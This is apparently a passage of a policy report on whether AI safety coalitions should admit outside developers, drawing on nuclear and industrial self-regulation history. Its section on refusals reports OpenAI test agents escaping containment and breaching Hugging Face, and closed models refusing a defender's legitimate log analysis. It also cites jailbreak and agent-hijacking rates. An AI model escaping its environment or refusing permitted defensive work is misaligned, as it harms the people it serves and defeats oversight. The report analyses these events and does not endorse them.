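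### Why these firms did not cut corners

None of the judgments describes a firm that responded to exclusion by making a less safe product, and a firm would have gained very little by doing so. In each industry, a third party such as a utility or an electrical inspector enforced the standards body's decision. The utility would still have refused to supply gas to a cheaper and more dangerous burner, and the inspector would still have rejected a worse conduit. An excluded firm could win customers only by getting the standards body's decision changed.

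An open-weight AI developer faces no such gatekeeper when users download its model and run it on their own chips. It faces a similar one only when a customer insists on certification, as a hospital or bank might. The developer then has a reason to seek approval and, if a rival has rigged the process, to sue.

Court reports also give a skewed picture of how excluded firms behave, because they cover the firms that sued and omit any that gave up, moved abroad or sold uncertified goods to customers who did not ask about certification. But in the two cases that reached a jury, the firms plainly wanted approval. Before suing, Hydrolevel asked for a correction and Indian Head went through the association's own procedure. By the admission test, both would have followed the rules if they had been treated fairly.

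The exclusions also did not lead members to abandon the standards. McDonnell & Miller and Allied had a strong incentive to defend codes that kept a rival's product off the market. The exclusions harmed the excluded firms and, if their products were any good, the people who could not buy them.

### How the United States cut off Britain

Nuclear weapons research began with much closer cooperation. In 1941 a British scientific committee, code-named MAUD, concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, and its report helped persuade the United States to build one. Churchill and Roosevelt signed an agreement at Quebec in 1943 that brought British scientists into the American project, including the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they wanted "full and effective" cooperation to continue.

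Congress ended most of the wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act. The act put information about making nuclear weapons and materials into a category called restricted data and barred officials from sharing it with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if Congress had known about the agreement.

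Britain lost access to American plant designs and all later weapons research, and no court could order Congress to share them. Britain built its own reactors at Windscale, in north-west England, to make plutonium. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design of the bomb, and on 3 October 1952 Britain exploded it inside a frigate moored off Western Australia.

### Whether exclusion caused the British bomb

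Britain was preparing to make bomb material before the McMahon Act, while it still expected American help. A small group of British ministers approved a reactor to produce plutonium in December 1945, a month after the promise of full cooperation and more than seven months before President Truman signed the act in August 1946. They took the formal decision to build a bomb in January 1947, which can make it look as if the act provoked the programme.

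Ministers also had motives that cooperation would not have removed. At a meeting in October 1946, some of them objected to the cost of a uranium enrichment plant, but Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overruled them. According to an official who was there, Bevin had just had a humiliating conversation with his American counterpart and wanted a British bomb with a Union Jack on top of it. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, concluded in *Independence and Deterrence* (1974) that the decision came more from general assumptions about Britain's place in the world than from any immediate military threat.

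Exclusion probably affected the size and form of Britain's nuclear programme. In 1949 the American and British governments discussed combining their efforts, with most of the bombs made in America and some reserved for Britain. The talks collapsed early in 1950 after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If the talks had succeeded, Britain might have built fewer plants of its own, but it would still have had bombs, and there is little sign that it would have stopped wanting them.

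Fuchs also complicates any simple case for inclusion. He was an insider when he passed on secrets, and he was arrested more than three years after Congress had shut the British out. The United States could not take back what Penney had learned, either. Britain could build a bomb alone partly because its scientists had worked on the project during the war.

### What the delay cost

Britain tested its first atomic bomb seven years after the United States and three years after the Soviet Union. American secrecy surely slowed the work, because British engineers had to figure out how to produce plutonium on an industrial scale with little help. American scientists found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb in 1951, after the United States had stopped sharing its research, so the British had to discover one for themselves. They tested a 1.8-megaton bomb in November 1957, five years after the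 first American hydrogen bomb test.

Britain's rush to build a hydrogen bomb compromised safety. Harold Macmillan's government wanted the bomb partly to show Washington that Britain was worth readmitting. The Windscale reactors had to produce tritium for the weapon as well as plutonium, and engineers modified the fuel to increase output. In October 1957 one of the reactors caught fire and released radioactive iodine, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. An official inquiry blamed the way operators had heated the reactor's graphite core to release stored energy, so exclusion did not directly cause the fire, but it added to the pressure on the people running the reactor. Macmillan kept the inquiry's full report secret, partly because he feared it would harm his negotiations with the Americans.

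Congress amended the law in the summer of 1958, and the United States and Britain signed a defence agreement that restored the exchange of weapons designs. The amendment allowed this only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. An ally could therefore regain access by doing what the original secrecy had tried to prevent. The British tests were not the only reason for the change, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made Washington keener to pool scientific effort. France tested its own bomb in 1960 but did not get comparable help for years.

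### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India tested a bomb before it was excluded. Canada had supplied a research reactor and the United States the heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in a device it exploded underground on 18 May 1974, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The countries that exported nuclear equipment responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Canada, began meeting in London in 1975, and the group published common export guidelines in 1978. In 1992 its members agreed to supply countries other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if those countries accepted international inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

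India could not meet that condition without giving up its weapons option, and it could not become a recognised nuclear power either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 reserved that status for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and India had refused to sign because it considered this discriminatory. Countries facing trade restrictions under the later ozone treaty could still join it, but India could not meet a deadline that had already passed.

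Suppliers began cutting India off before the group had agreed its rules. Canada withdrew from a half-finished power station in Rajasthan, and Indian engineers completed its second reactor in 1981. The United States stopped supplying fuel for another plant at Tarapur, near Mumbai, because a 1978 law required full inspection. France, another member of the group, took over the supply in the early 1980s, which the group's rules still allowed.

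India adapted the Canadian reactor design and learned to make its own heavy water and fuel. Indian officials have often credited the embargo with this self-reliance. But Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded the programme in the 1940s, had sought self-reliance from the start, and by 1964 India had a plant to extract plutonium. As with Britain, exclusion reinforced a policy the country had already chosen.

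The embargo's effect on electricity is easier to see. In the 1980s India's government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had less than 3,000 by then. Poor management and lack of money explain some of the shortfall. By 2008 uranium was so scarce that India's reactors were running at about half their capacity. The weapons programme needed far less uranium and used facilities that inspectors never saw, and India tested five more devices in May 1998. The embargo did more harm to the civilian work, which nobody objected to, than to the military work it was meant to stop.

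On 6 September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection rule. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and to place 14 of its 22 existing and planned reactors under inspection. It also promised to tighten its export controls and continue its voluntary halt to testing. This is some evidence that access can change an outsider's conduct, because inspectors gained entry to reactors previously closed to them. But India kept its weapons and left eight reactors uninspected, and critics pointed out that imported fuel for power stations would free Indian uranium for bombs. The exemption let India trade with the group's members but gave it no vote in the group, and China objected when India applied for membership in 2016.

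### Countries that gave up

Britain and India are famous because they built nuclear weapons despite being shut out, which makes denial look less effective than it was. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s and arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors and cast doubt on the whole alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

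South Korea's desire for a bomb was not obviously weaker than Britain's or India's. It faced a hostile neighbour across a ceasefire line, and the United States had recently withdrawn a division of troops. But South Korea could not yet make the equipment itself, and it depended on the United States for its defence. Denial worked because it came with a threat South Korea could not ignore and the promise of a continuing alliance if it complied.

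### Courts, capability and time

A developer's options after exclusion depend heavily on who excluded it. If an American standards body fails a startup's model and customers insist on approval, the startup can allege a rigged process and sue, which lets it challenge the coalition without releasing anything dangerous. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips is in Britain's position, because a foreign government has excluded it for national security reasons. Its realistic choices are to build its own chips, find another supplier or bargain through its own government.

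Courts are also slow. Indian Head got its final judgment eight years after the packed meeting, and Hydrolevel had gone out of business before its trial. AI developers' leads last months, so a startup may need an injunction or a quick appeal inside the coalition far more than damages a decade later. Without either, it might reasonably decide that publishing its weights is a better use of its money than hiring lawyers.

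Denial is most effective against outsiders that have neither the money nor the skill to build alone. Moonshot and DeepSeek already have working models, trained staff and published research. Cutting them off now resembles cutting off Britain in 1946 more than refusing South Korea its plant in 1976. But even though Britain knew how to make a bomb, it took years to produce enough plutonium for a test. A lack of advanced chips may similarly hold back a developer that knows exactly how it would use them.

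Such a delay helps only if members use the time to reduce the danger. Six years passed between the American act and the British test, and the great powers reached no agreement to control nuclear weapons in that time. An AI coalition that gains six months by shutting rivals out could repair vulnerable networks, as in the seven-company example. If it builds stronger models instead, the outsider will catch up later, but the leading models will be more dangerous by then and the outsider will have less reason to trust the members.

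## How have left-out AI developers and coalition members behaved?

AI safety coalitions have existed for little more than three years, since Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. In that time, outsiders have formed their own groups, taken much of the market for downloadable models and adopted some of the members' safety practices. Two prominent members have loosened their own safety policies. Companies rarely say that they acted because a coalition left them out, so the evidence comes mostly from timing and from comparisons between similar companies.

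### Rival groups

Meta did not belong to the Forum at first. Later in 2023, it and IBM launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including AMD, Intel, Hugging Face and Harvard University. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* reported that the group planned to write standards for evaluating AI, list safety tools it had vetted and encourage developers to use them. The Forum's four founders and Amazon did not join. The two groups had similar aims, but the Forum's members mostly kept their models closed, while the companies leading the Alliance favoured openness.

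The Alliance looks like a substitute that outsiders built for themselves, though Meta was already publishing the weights of its Llama models and would have wanted other companies to build on them even if the Forum had invited it. Meta also limited its openness by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get its permission to use Llama 2.

Meta is also a rare case where the admission test can be applied directly, because it joined the Forum in 2024. It kept publishing weights after joining. The Forum does not ask members to keep their weights private, so admission gave Meta no reason to stop. Özcan and colleagues found that when Meta released its most advanced models in 2025, it did not publish an assessment of them against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to disclosing one.

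The open-weights letter of 24 July 2026 was a reaction to the American government. Four days earlier, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had just accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

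Microsoft guided the letter's creation, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories at its launch. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three biggest names missing that day, would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI then signed, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

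The signatories concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

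Exclusion from a safety coalition explains very little of this. Of the six companies on the Forum's 2025 membership list, all except Anthropic signed. Seven of the ten companies that joined the Paris Call in November had also signed, so they evidently saw no conflict between making safety commitments and opposing restrictions on open weights.

The American testing programme's exemption for open-weight models came eleven days after the letter. The signatories may have influenced it, but the administration already favoured American open-weight models, so the timing is weak evidence that they did.

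Nvidia and more than 30 other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance three days after the letter, to build and share open tools for AI security. Shivam's *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* describes the alliance as a more demanding commitment than the letter, because members contribute research, code and models. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* describes some of the contributions. Microsoft offered a system of AI agents that find software bugs and prove attackers could exploit them, and Hugging Face offered a file format that keeps malicious code out of model weights. SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, said it planned to publish the weights of its Grok models.

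By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members. Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere joined, but OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the main Chinese developers did not.

The alliance's members made no promises comparable to the Seoul commitments. Nvidia's announcement calls for strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation, but no company commits in it to testing a model before release or withholding a dangerous one. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes the alliance's most substantial plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft guidelines, the organisers would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, inform those affected, look for controls that repeatedly fail and publish recommendations.

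SAFE could give small companies some of the warnings that the Forum's members can share among themselves. Exclusion may well have made a new exchange more appealing to a security startup that does not meet the Forum's capability criterion. But exclusion does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon support the alliance, since they belong to both groups, or why Nvidia does, since it sells the chips that run open models.

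### When closed models refused to help

The alliance's founders cited a different grievance, which arose in July 2026 when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their contained environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent the log to frontier models through their developers' commercial services. The developers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the frontier models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis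 that would usually take days.

Hugging Face tried the members' models first and turned to Zhipu's only when they refused, which shows that the denial of access sent a customer to an outsider. Anthropic could probably have kept the work if it had been able to verify that the request came from a victim of the attack. Hugging Face also found a second advantage in GLM-5.2, because the stolen credentials in the log never left its servers, so it might choose a model it can run itself next time even if the closed services improve. It wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

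But no coalition had denied Hugging Face anything. Hugging Face was a customer of Anthropic, which set its own rules about which requests to refuse. Zhipu was outside the Forum but had signed the Seoul commitments, so it was not left out of every coalition. The episode is better evidence about refusals than about membership. If several coalition members agreed to refuse the same kinds of request, defenders would have fewer alternatives and more reason to keep an outsider's model ready.

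In a similar case, Sacks wrote that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. He was arguing at the time for fewer limits on American models, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about his account.

### How much of the market Chinese models have taken

Most of the figures on open-weight models come from two websites, Hugging Face and OpenRouter. Hugging Face (2026) reports downloads from its own site, and *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses the site's data to track about 1,500 leading language models. *State of AI* (2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. It measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* gives the yearly average from those records.

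| Measure | Period | Chinese models' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads from Hugging Face | Year to early 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of leading open language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, top open models only | January 2026 | 72.7% | Lambert and Brand |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, open and closed models | 2025 | 13% on average, nearly 30% in some weeks | *State of AI*, ARY News |

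Chinese models came to dominate the use of open models on OpenRouter, but in 2025 their share of all usage there was much smaller, because closed models from outside China averaged 70 per cent. Their share later grew, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that Chinese developers handled more than 45 per cent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens by April 2026. That figure excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and companies that run downloaded models on their own machines.

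Academic researchers also favour Chinese models when they choose open ones. Among research papers that relied on a single model family, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) attributed 60.5 per cent of open-weight use to Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone accounted for about half.

Downloads are a poor guide to competition at the frontier. Automated software tests may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company that downloads a large model once and serves a million customers with it adds one download. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) accounted for about three-quarters of downloads. The largest DeepSeek models have more than 600 billion. In February 2026, six small models from one Qwen series had about as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot,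 MiniMax and Zhipu combined. An agreement to hold back frontier models would hardly affect demand for such small models.

Members' restraint also can't explain the growth, because no coalition was limiting how fast its members could develop or sell their products when Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. On OpenRouter, Chinese models mainly displaced Meta, another open-weight developer. Meta's share of the tokens processed by the leading open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero a year later. Meta was a member of the Forum throughout, and it lost those users after publishing few new models.

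Price is a better explanation. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese developers publish their weights and charge far less than their foreign competitors for advanced products. Publishing the weights also lowers the price, because any company with servers can offer the model and competition pushes the price close to the cost of computing. Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but that the savings are very large once an open model can do the job. Licences also matter. According to the Manhattan Institute, 81 per cent of the larger Chinese models carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

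Chinese companies also copied DeepSeek's success with open models. After DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025, Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. MiniMax, which had also favoured closed models, switched to open ones too. Both companies were outside the American coalitions before and after they switched, so exclusion alone cannot explain why they did so in 2025. Luong describes openness as a national strategy, in which wide adoption leads to improvements that bring more users.

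American export controls may have helped encourage open releases by limiting developers' access to chips, since the users of an open-weight model supply the chips to run it. However, a government imposed those controls, not a safety coalition. Their effect is also hard to separate from other causes, and Meta and Mistral published weights without facing such controls.

Moonshot is the closest match to the hypothetical seventh company because Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026, was near the frontier. Anthropic had suspended two models under export controls but restored access to them on 1 July, so their absence did not leave a lasting gap for Kimi K3 to fill. An invitation to join the Forum would probably not have stopped the release, because Moonshot already published weights regularly and some Forum members do too. The chance to see members' test results might have persuaded Moonshot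 to delay the release or add safeguards, but nothing in its conduct shows that it wanted those results.

### Safety practices inside and outside the coalitions

OpenAI and its Chinese competitors released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of each other in 2025, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel describe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* how OpenAI delayed its model, gpt-oss, for extra safety tests. Its staff trained a copy to perform malicious tasks to learn what the model could do if misused. They concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. DeepSeek and Alibaba then released their models without presenting comparable evaluations.

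The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in the same year. According to the Manhattan Institute, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when the testers used common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The American models in the comparison complied with 8 per cent. Attackers were also 12 times more likely, on average, to hijack an AI agent running on a DeepSeek model than one running on GPT-5 or Opus 4.

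The differences are large, though the testers worked for a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival. Openness does not explain them, since OpenAI's gpt-oss also has open weights and resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the test.

However, the gap in resistance to jailbreaks matters less than it seems for deliberate misuse, because people have already published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards, and a determined attacker who uses one doesn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI's safeguards mostly protect ordinary users, for instance when an attacker tries to take over an agent that a company has set up in good faith. The useful precaution against someone who strips the safeguards is to measure what a malicious version could do before release, as OpenAI did, while the developer can still keep the weights private.

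Forum membership is a poor predictor of which developers take such care. OpenAI helped found the Forum but would very likely have tested gpt-oss without it. Meta, also a member, published no assessment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's testing, so a developer can evaluate one model thoroughly before release and still lose control of other models during a test.

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which required it to publish methods for assessing severe risks. More than a year later, Özcan and colleagues found that the company had published only a framework for screening what users ask its models, with no further tests of dangerous capabilities. Signing had changed its published practice very little. In August 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

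Mistral reportedly accepted the European code of practice, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, a law that applies in its home market. DeepSeek works under Chinese rules that cover open and closed models but concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights. The American testers found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, as one would expect of a company that takes its own government's rules seriously. A developer's domestic rules may therefore explain more of its safety practice than its place in any coalition does.

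It is hard to blame exclusion for DeepSeek's weak safeguards. Developers only had to sign the Seoul commitments to join, and Zhipu did. The organisers may never have asked DeepSeek, which was much less prominent in May 2024, but no rule excluded Chinese or open-weight developers. The Forum is a more interesting case under the admission test, because DeepSeek would have had to meet its safety criteria to join. If DeepSeek had wanted the benefits of membership enough to do that, admission would have improved its practice. However, no application or expression of interest from DeepSeek has come to light.

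### Members that loosened their own rules

OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets it adjust its safeguards if any "frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. That wording covers Google and Anthropic, OpenAI's fellow members of the Forum, as well as DeepSeek. OpenAI added the clause three months after DeepSeek released R1 but named no company, so the timing alone doesn't show that an outsider prompted it. OpenAI also did not use the clause a few months later, when it held gpt-oss back for testing although other companies were publishing similar models with less care.

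When Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026, it did not name a rival either. Its new condition for a delay covers every competitor at or close to the frontier. OpenAI and Google were level with Anthropic at the time, while the leading Chinese open-weight models were several months behind. Moonshot and DeepSeek may count as close, but even if both had stopped all work, Anthropic would still have faced rivals inside the Forum. Admitting more outsiders would therefore not have met the condition, which requires evidence about each competitor that Forum membership does not provide.

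Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so whether either change amounts to defection depends on those terms. But each signatory sets its own threshold for intolerable risk. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards in response to a rival and judged the remaining risk tolerable, it could claim to have kept its word. Anthropic would break its commitment if it kept developing a model whose risks exceeded its own threshold, even if its new policy allowed it. Rewriting the policy makes such a breach easier but is not itself a breach.

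OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss shows a less obvious way that outsiders can weaken members' restraint. OpenAI approved the model partly because other available models were about as dangerous, and Özcan and colleagues call this kind of standard a moving target. Suppose every company is willing to release a model up to 5 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the most dangerous available model will be 63 per cent more dangerous than at the start, even though every company followed the rule. An outsider that ignores the rule can raise the baseline much faster, and members can then follow without changing their policies.

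This process depends on what members release as well as what outsiders release. Meta's Llama models were part of the baseline for gpt-oss, and gpt-oss is now part of the baseline for the next model. A coalition could slow the process by agreeing on a fixed limit that would bind its members even after an outsider had passed it.

Competition from outsiders has also encouraged members to release models openly. Hugging Face says Western organisations are urgently seeking alternatives to Chinese models, and counts gpt-oss and Google's Gemma among the efforts to supply them. No coalition forbids its members to publish weights, so these companies broke no agreement, but they did give up the ability to withdraw a model. The response has had some commercial success. Lambert and Brand found that the larger version of gpt-oss had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads normal for a successful model of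 its size, while DeepSeek's V3.2 had far fewer than normal for its size.

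## When is a small coalition justified, and when does it serve its members?

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but more than a year later it had published little of what they required. Supporters of small coalitions can argue that sixteen companies may have found it easy to agree on a demanding text that nobody would enforce. Four or five companies that watched one another closely might achieve more, but they might also write rules that make it harder for others to compete with them.

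### The case for few members

A small group can agree faster. Suppose an agreement needs every member's consent, and each developer independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a given draft. The chance that all of them accept it is about 74 per cent with six developers and about 21 per cent with thirty.

Breaches are also easier to see in a small coalition. Each of six developers has only five others to monitor, while each member of a group of thirty may leave the monitoring to someone else. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that one member of a small group may value the common good enough to contribute more than its share. He thought a large group needs penalties to prevent free-riding.

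Small groups may also keep secrets better. A detailed report on how a model helped someone design a pathogen would help anyone who wanted to do the same. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 11 per cent with six recipients and 64 per cent with fifty. This is a good reason to limit who sees the details, but it doesn't justify exempting a developer from the rules or failing to warn it that its own model may have the same ability.

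The last argument is that new members dilute standards. If everyone must consent, the least willing member sets the limit. Dilution can also happen after members agree on a text, because careless companies may join for the reputation and then do nothing. Economists call this adverse selection, and the chemical industry is a test case.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. It required all of the association's roughly 180 member companies to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing waste but let each one choose how much. One of the association's board members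 described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress every year, and the association expelled nobody for failing.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared the programme's members with the rest of the American chemical industry from 1987 to 1996. They covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They added up each plant's reported toxic releases, weighting each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally release that year. They classed a plant as dirty if it released more than this and clean if it released less.

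Member companies were larger and better known than non-members, but also polluted more for their size and sector. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but few companies joined or left in those years, so this comparison rested on few cases. The study is therefore weak evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and better evidence that it didn't speed it up.

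The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention to the companies outside it. They also admit that members may have reported their releases more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier.

This result gives little support to the idea that keeping membership small protects standards. Only about one chemical company in ten belonged to Responsible Care, yet the programme still had a disproportionate share of poor performers. King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. They blamed the lack of penalties, which antitrust law often prevents a trade association from imposing. King later reported in a Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise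 and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more successful programmes often use outside inspectors and rely on governments or campaign groups to discipline members.

### A coalition that took in everyone

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged to it from the start. The 27 members it had in 2007 paid for a staff of about 360 and lent more than 600 of their own experts in a year to help inspect one another's plants.

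INPO gives each plant a numerical score and expects its operator to fix any problems. If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort INPO can suspend the company, which would make it harder for the plant to get insurance, but it had never needed to do so. Jim von Suskil of the utility NRG Energy told Claims Journal (2010) that chief executives also face hard questions from their peers about results and decisions.

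In the early 1980s a typical American nuclear plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median had passed 91 per cent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and it shares the credit with government regulators. INPO also failed to prevent serious damage to a reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It blamed the damage, discovered in 2002, partly on a poor safety culture.

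INPO shows that a coalition can admit careless operators without lowering its standards if it can inspect them and penalize those that refuse to cooperate. But it had advantages that an AI coalition lacks. King and Lenox, drawing on the work of Joseph Rees, note that regulation limited competition between utilities, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a company that ignored its peers. INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered the plant to close. Running safely also saves members money. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

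Not all new nuclear companies have joined INPO as the utilities did. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government pilot scheme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because INPO's model might not suit small reactors. These startups are not yet running power stations, so they have less to learn from INPO than a utility does, and some may join later to satisfy insurers. INPO has invited newcomers to an advisory committee where they can influence how INPO works.

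INPO was complete and still fairly small, with 27 members. An AI coalition that admitted every frontier developer could be too, since few companies can afford to work at the frontier. A coalition can therefore have the benefits of a small group without turning away any frontier developer that accepts its rules and inspections.

### How a safety rule can help those who write it

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed this strategy in 1983 under the name "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a leading developer sells 100 units of its service, and a new testing rule adds $1 to its cost per unit but $3 to its rivals'. If the rivals then raise their prices and the market price rises by $2, a leader that still sells 100 units earns $100 more than before.

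Fixed costs fall more heavily on small companies. A $20 million audit takes 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, but 40 per cent at one with sales of $50 million. The audit doesn't make the small company's next sale more expensive, so it may not affect prices at first. But the company may close because of the cost, or its founders may never start it, and the market leader can then take the customers it would have served.

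A voluntary coalition can't do this alone, because outsiders can ignore its rules. It needs a government to make them law or customers to insist on them, as the gas utilities allegedly did when Radiant's burner lacked a seal.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, a process now known as regulatory capture. A government can give companies money, keep out newcomers, hinder substitutes for their products or fix prices. Stigler explained that governments might cooperate because a few companies each gain a lot from such help and will spend heavily on lobbying for it, while each customer loses too little to bother finding out. As an example of keeping out newcomers, he observed that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since 1938.

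Regulatory capture is easiest when nobody organises against it, but in AI, rich companies such as Nvidia and Meta have lobbied against restrictions on open-weight models. These companies profit from the absence of rules, so by Stigler's reasoning, an exemption for open-weight models deserves as much suspicion as a testing rule.

### The charge against the leading developers

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has made the accusation of capture most persistently. After Amodei published his principles for legislation in November, Sacks called the proposed duties "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story. He thought the duties would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses use. In August he had warned that models would wait in long queues for approval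 from a regulator he called a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that large restaurant chains probably also find it easier to comply with regulations, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with food safety rules.

Sacks's most specific objection is to the threshold at which a law would apply. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his 17 October post about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold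 does cover more companies as computing power gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $10 million in four years, and more startups would cross the threshold without getting closer to the frontier.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice, said at Georgetown University on 15 September that companies seeking both new rules and an antitrust exemption are asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, wrote that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests must not write the rules "behind an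 antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with the companies he was criticising, but it later signed the Paris Call, so he was evidently willing to accept some safety commitments.

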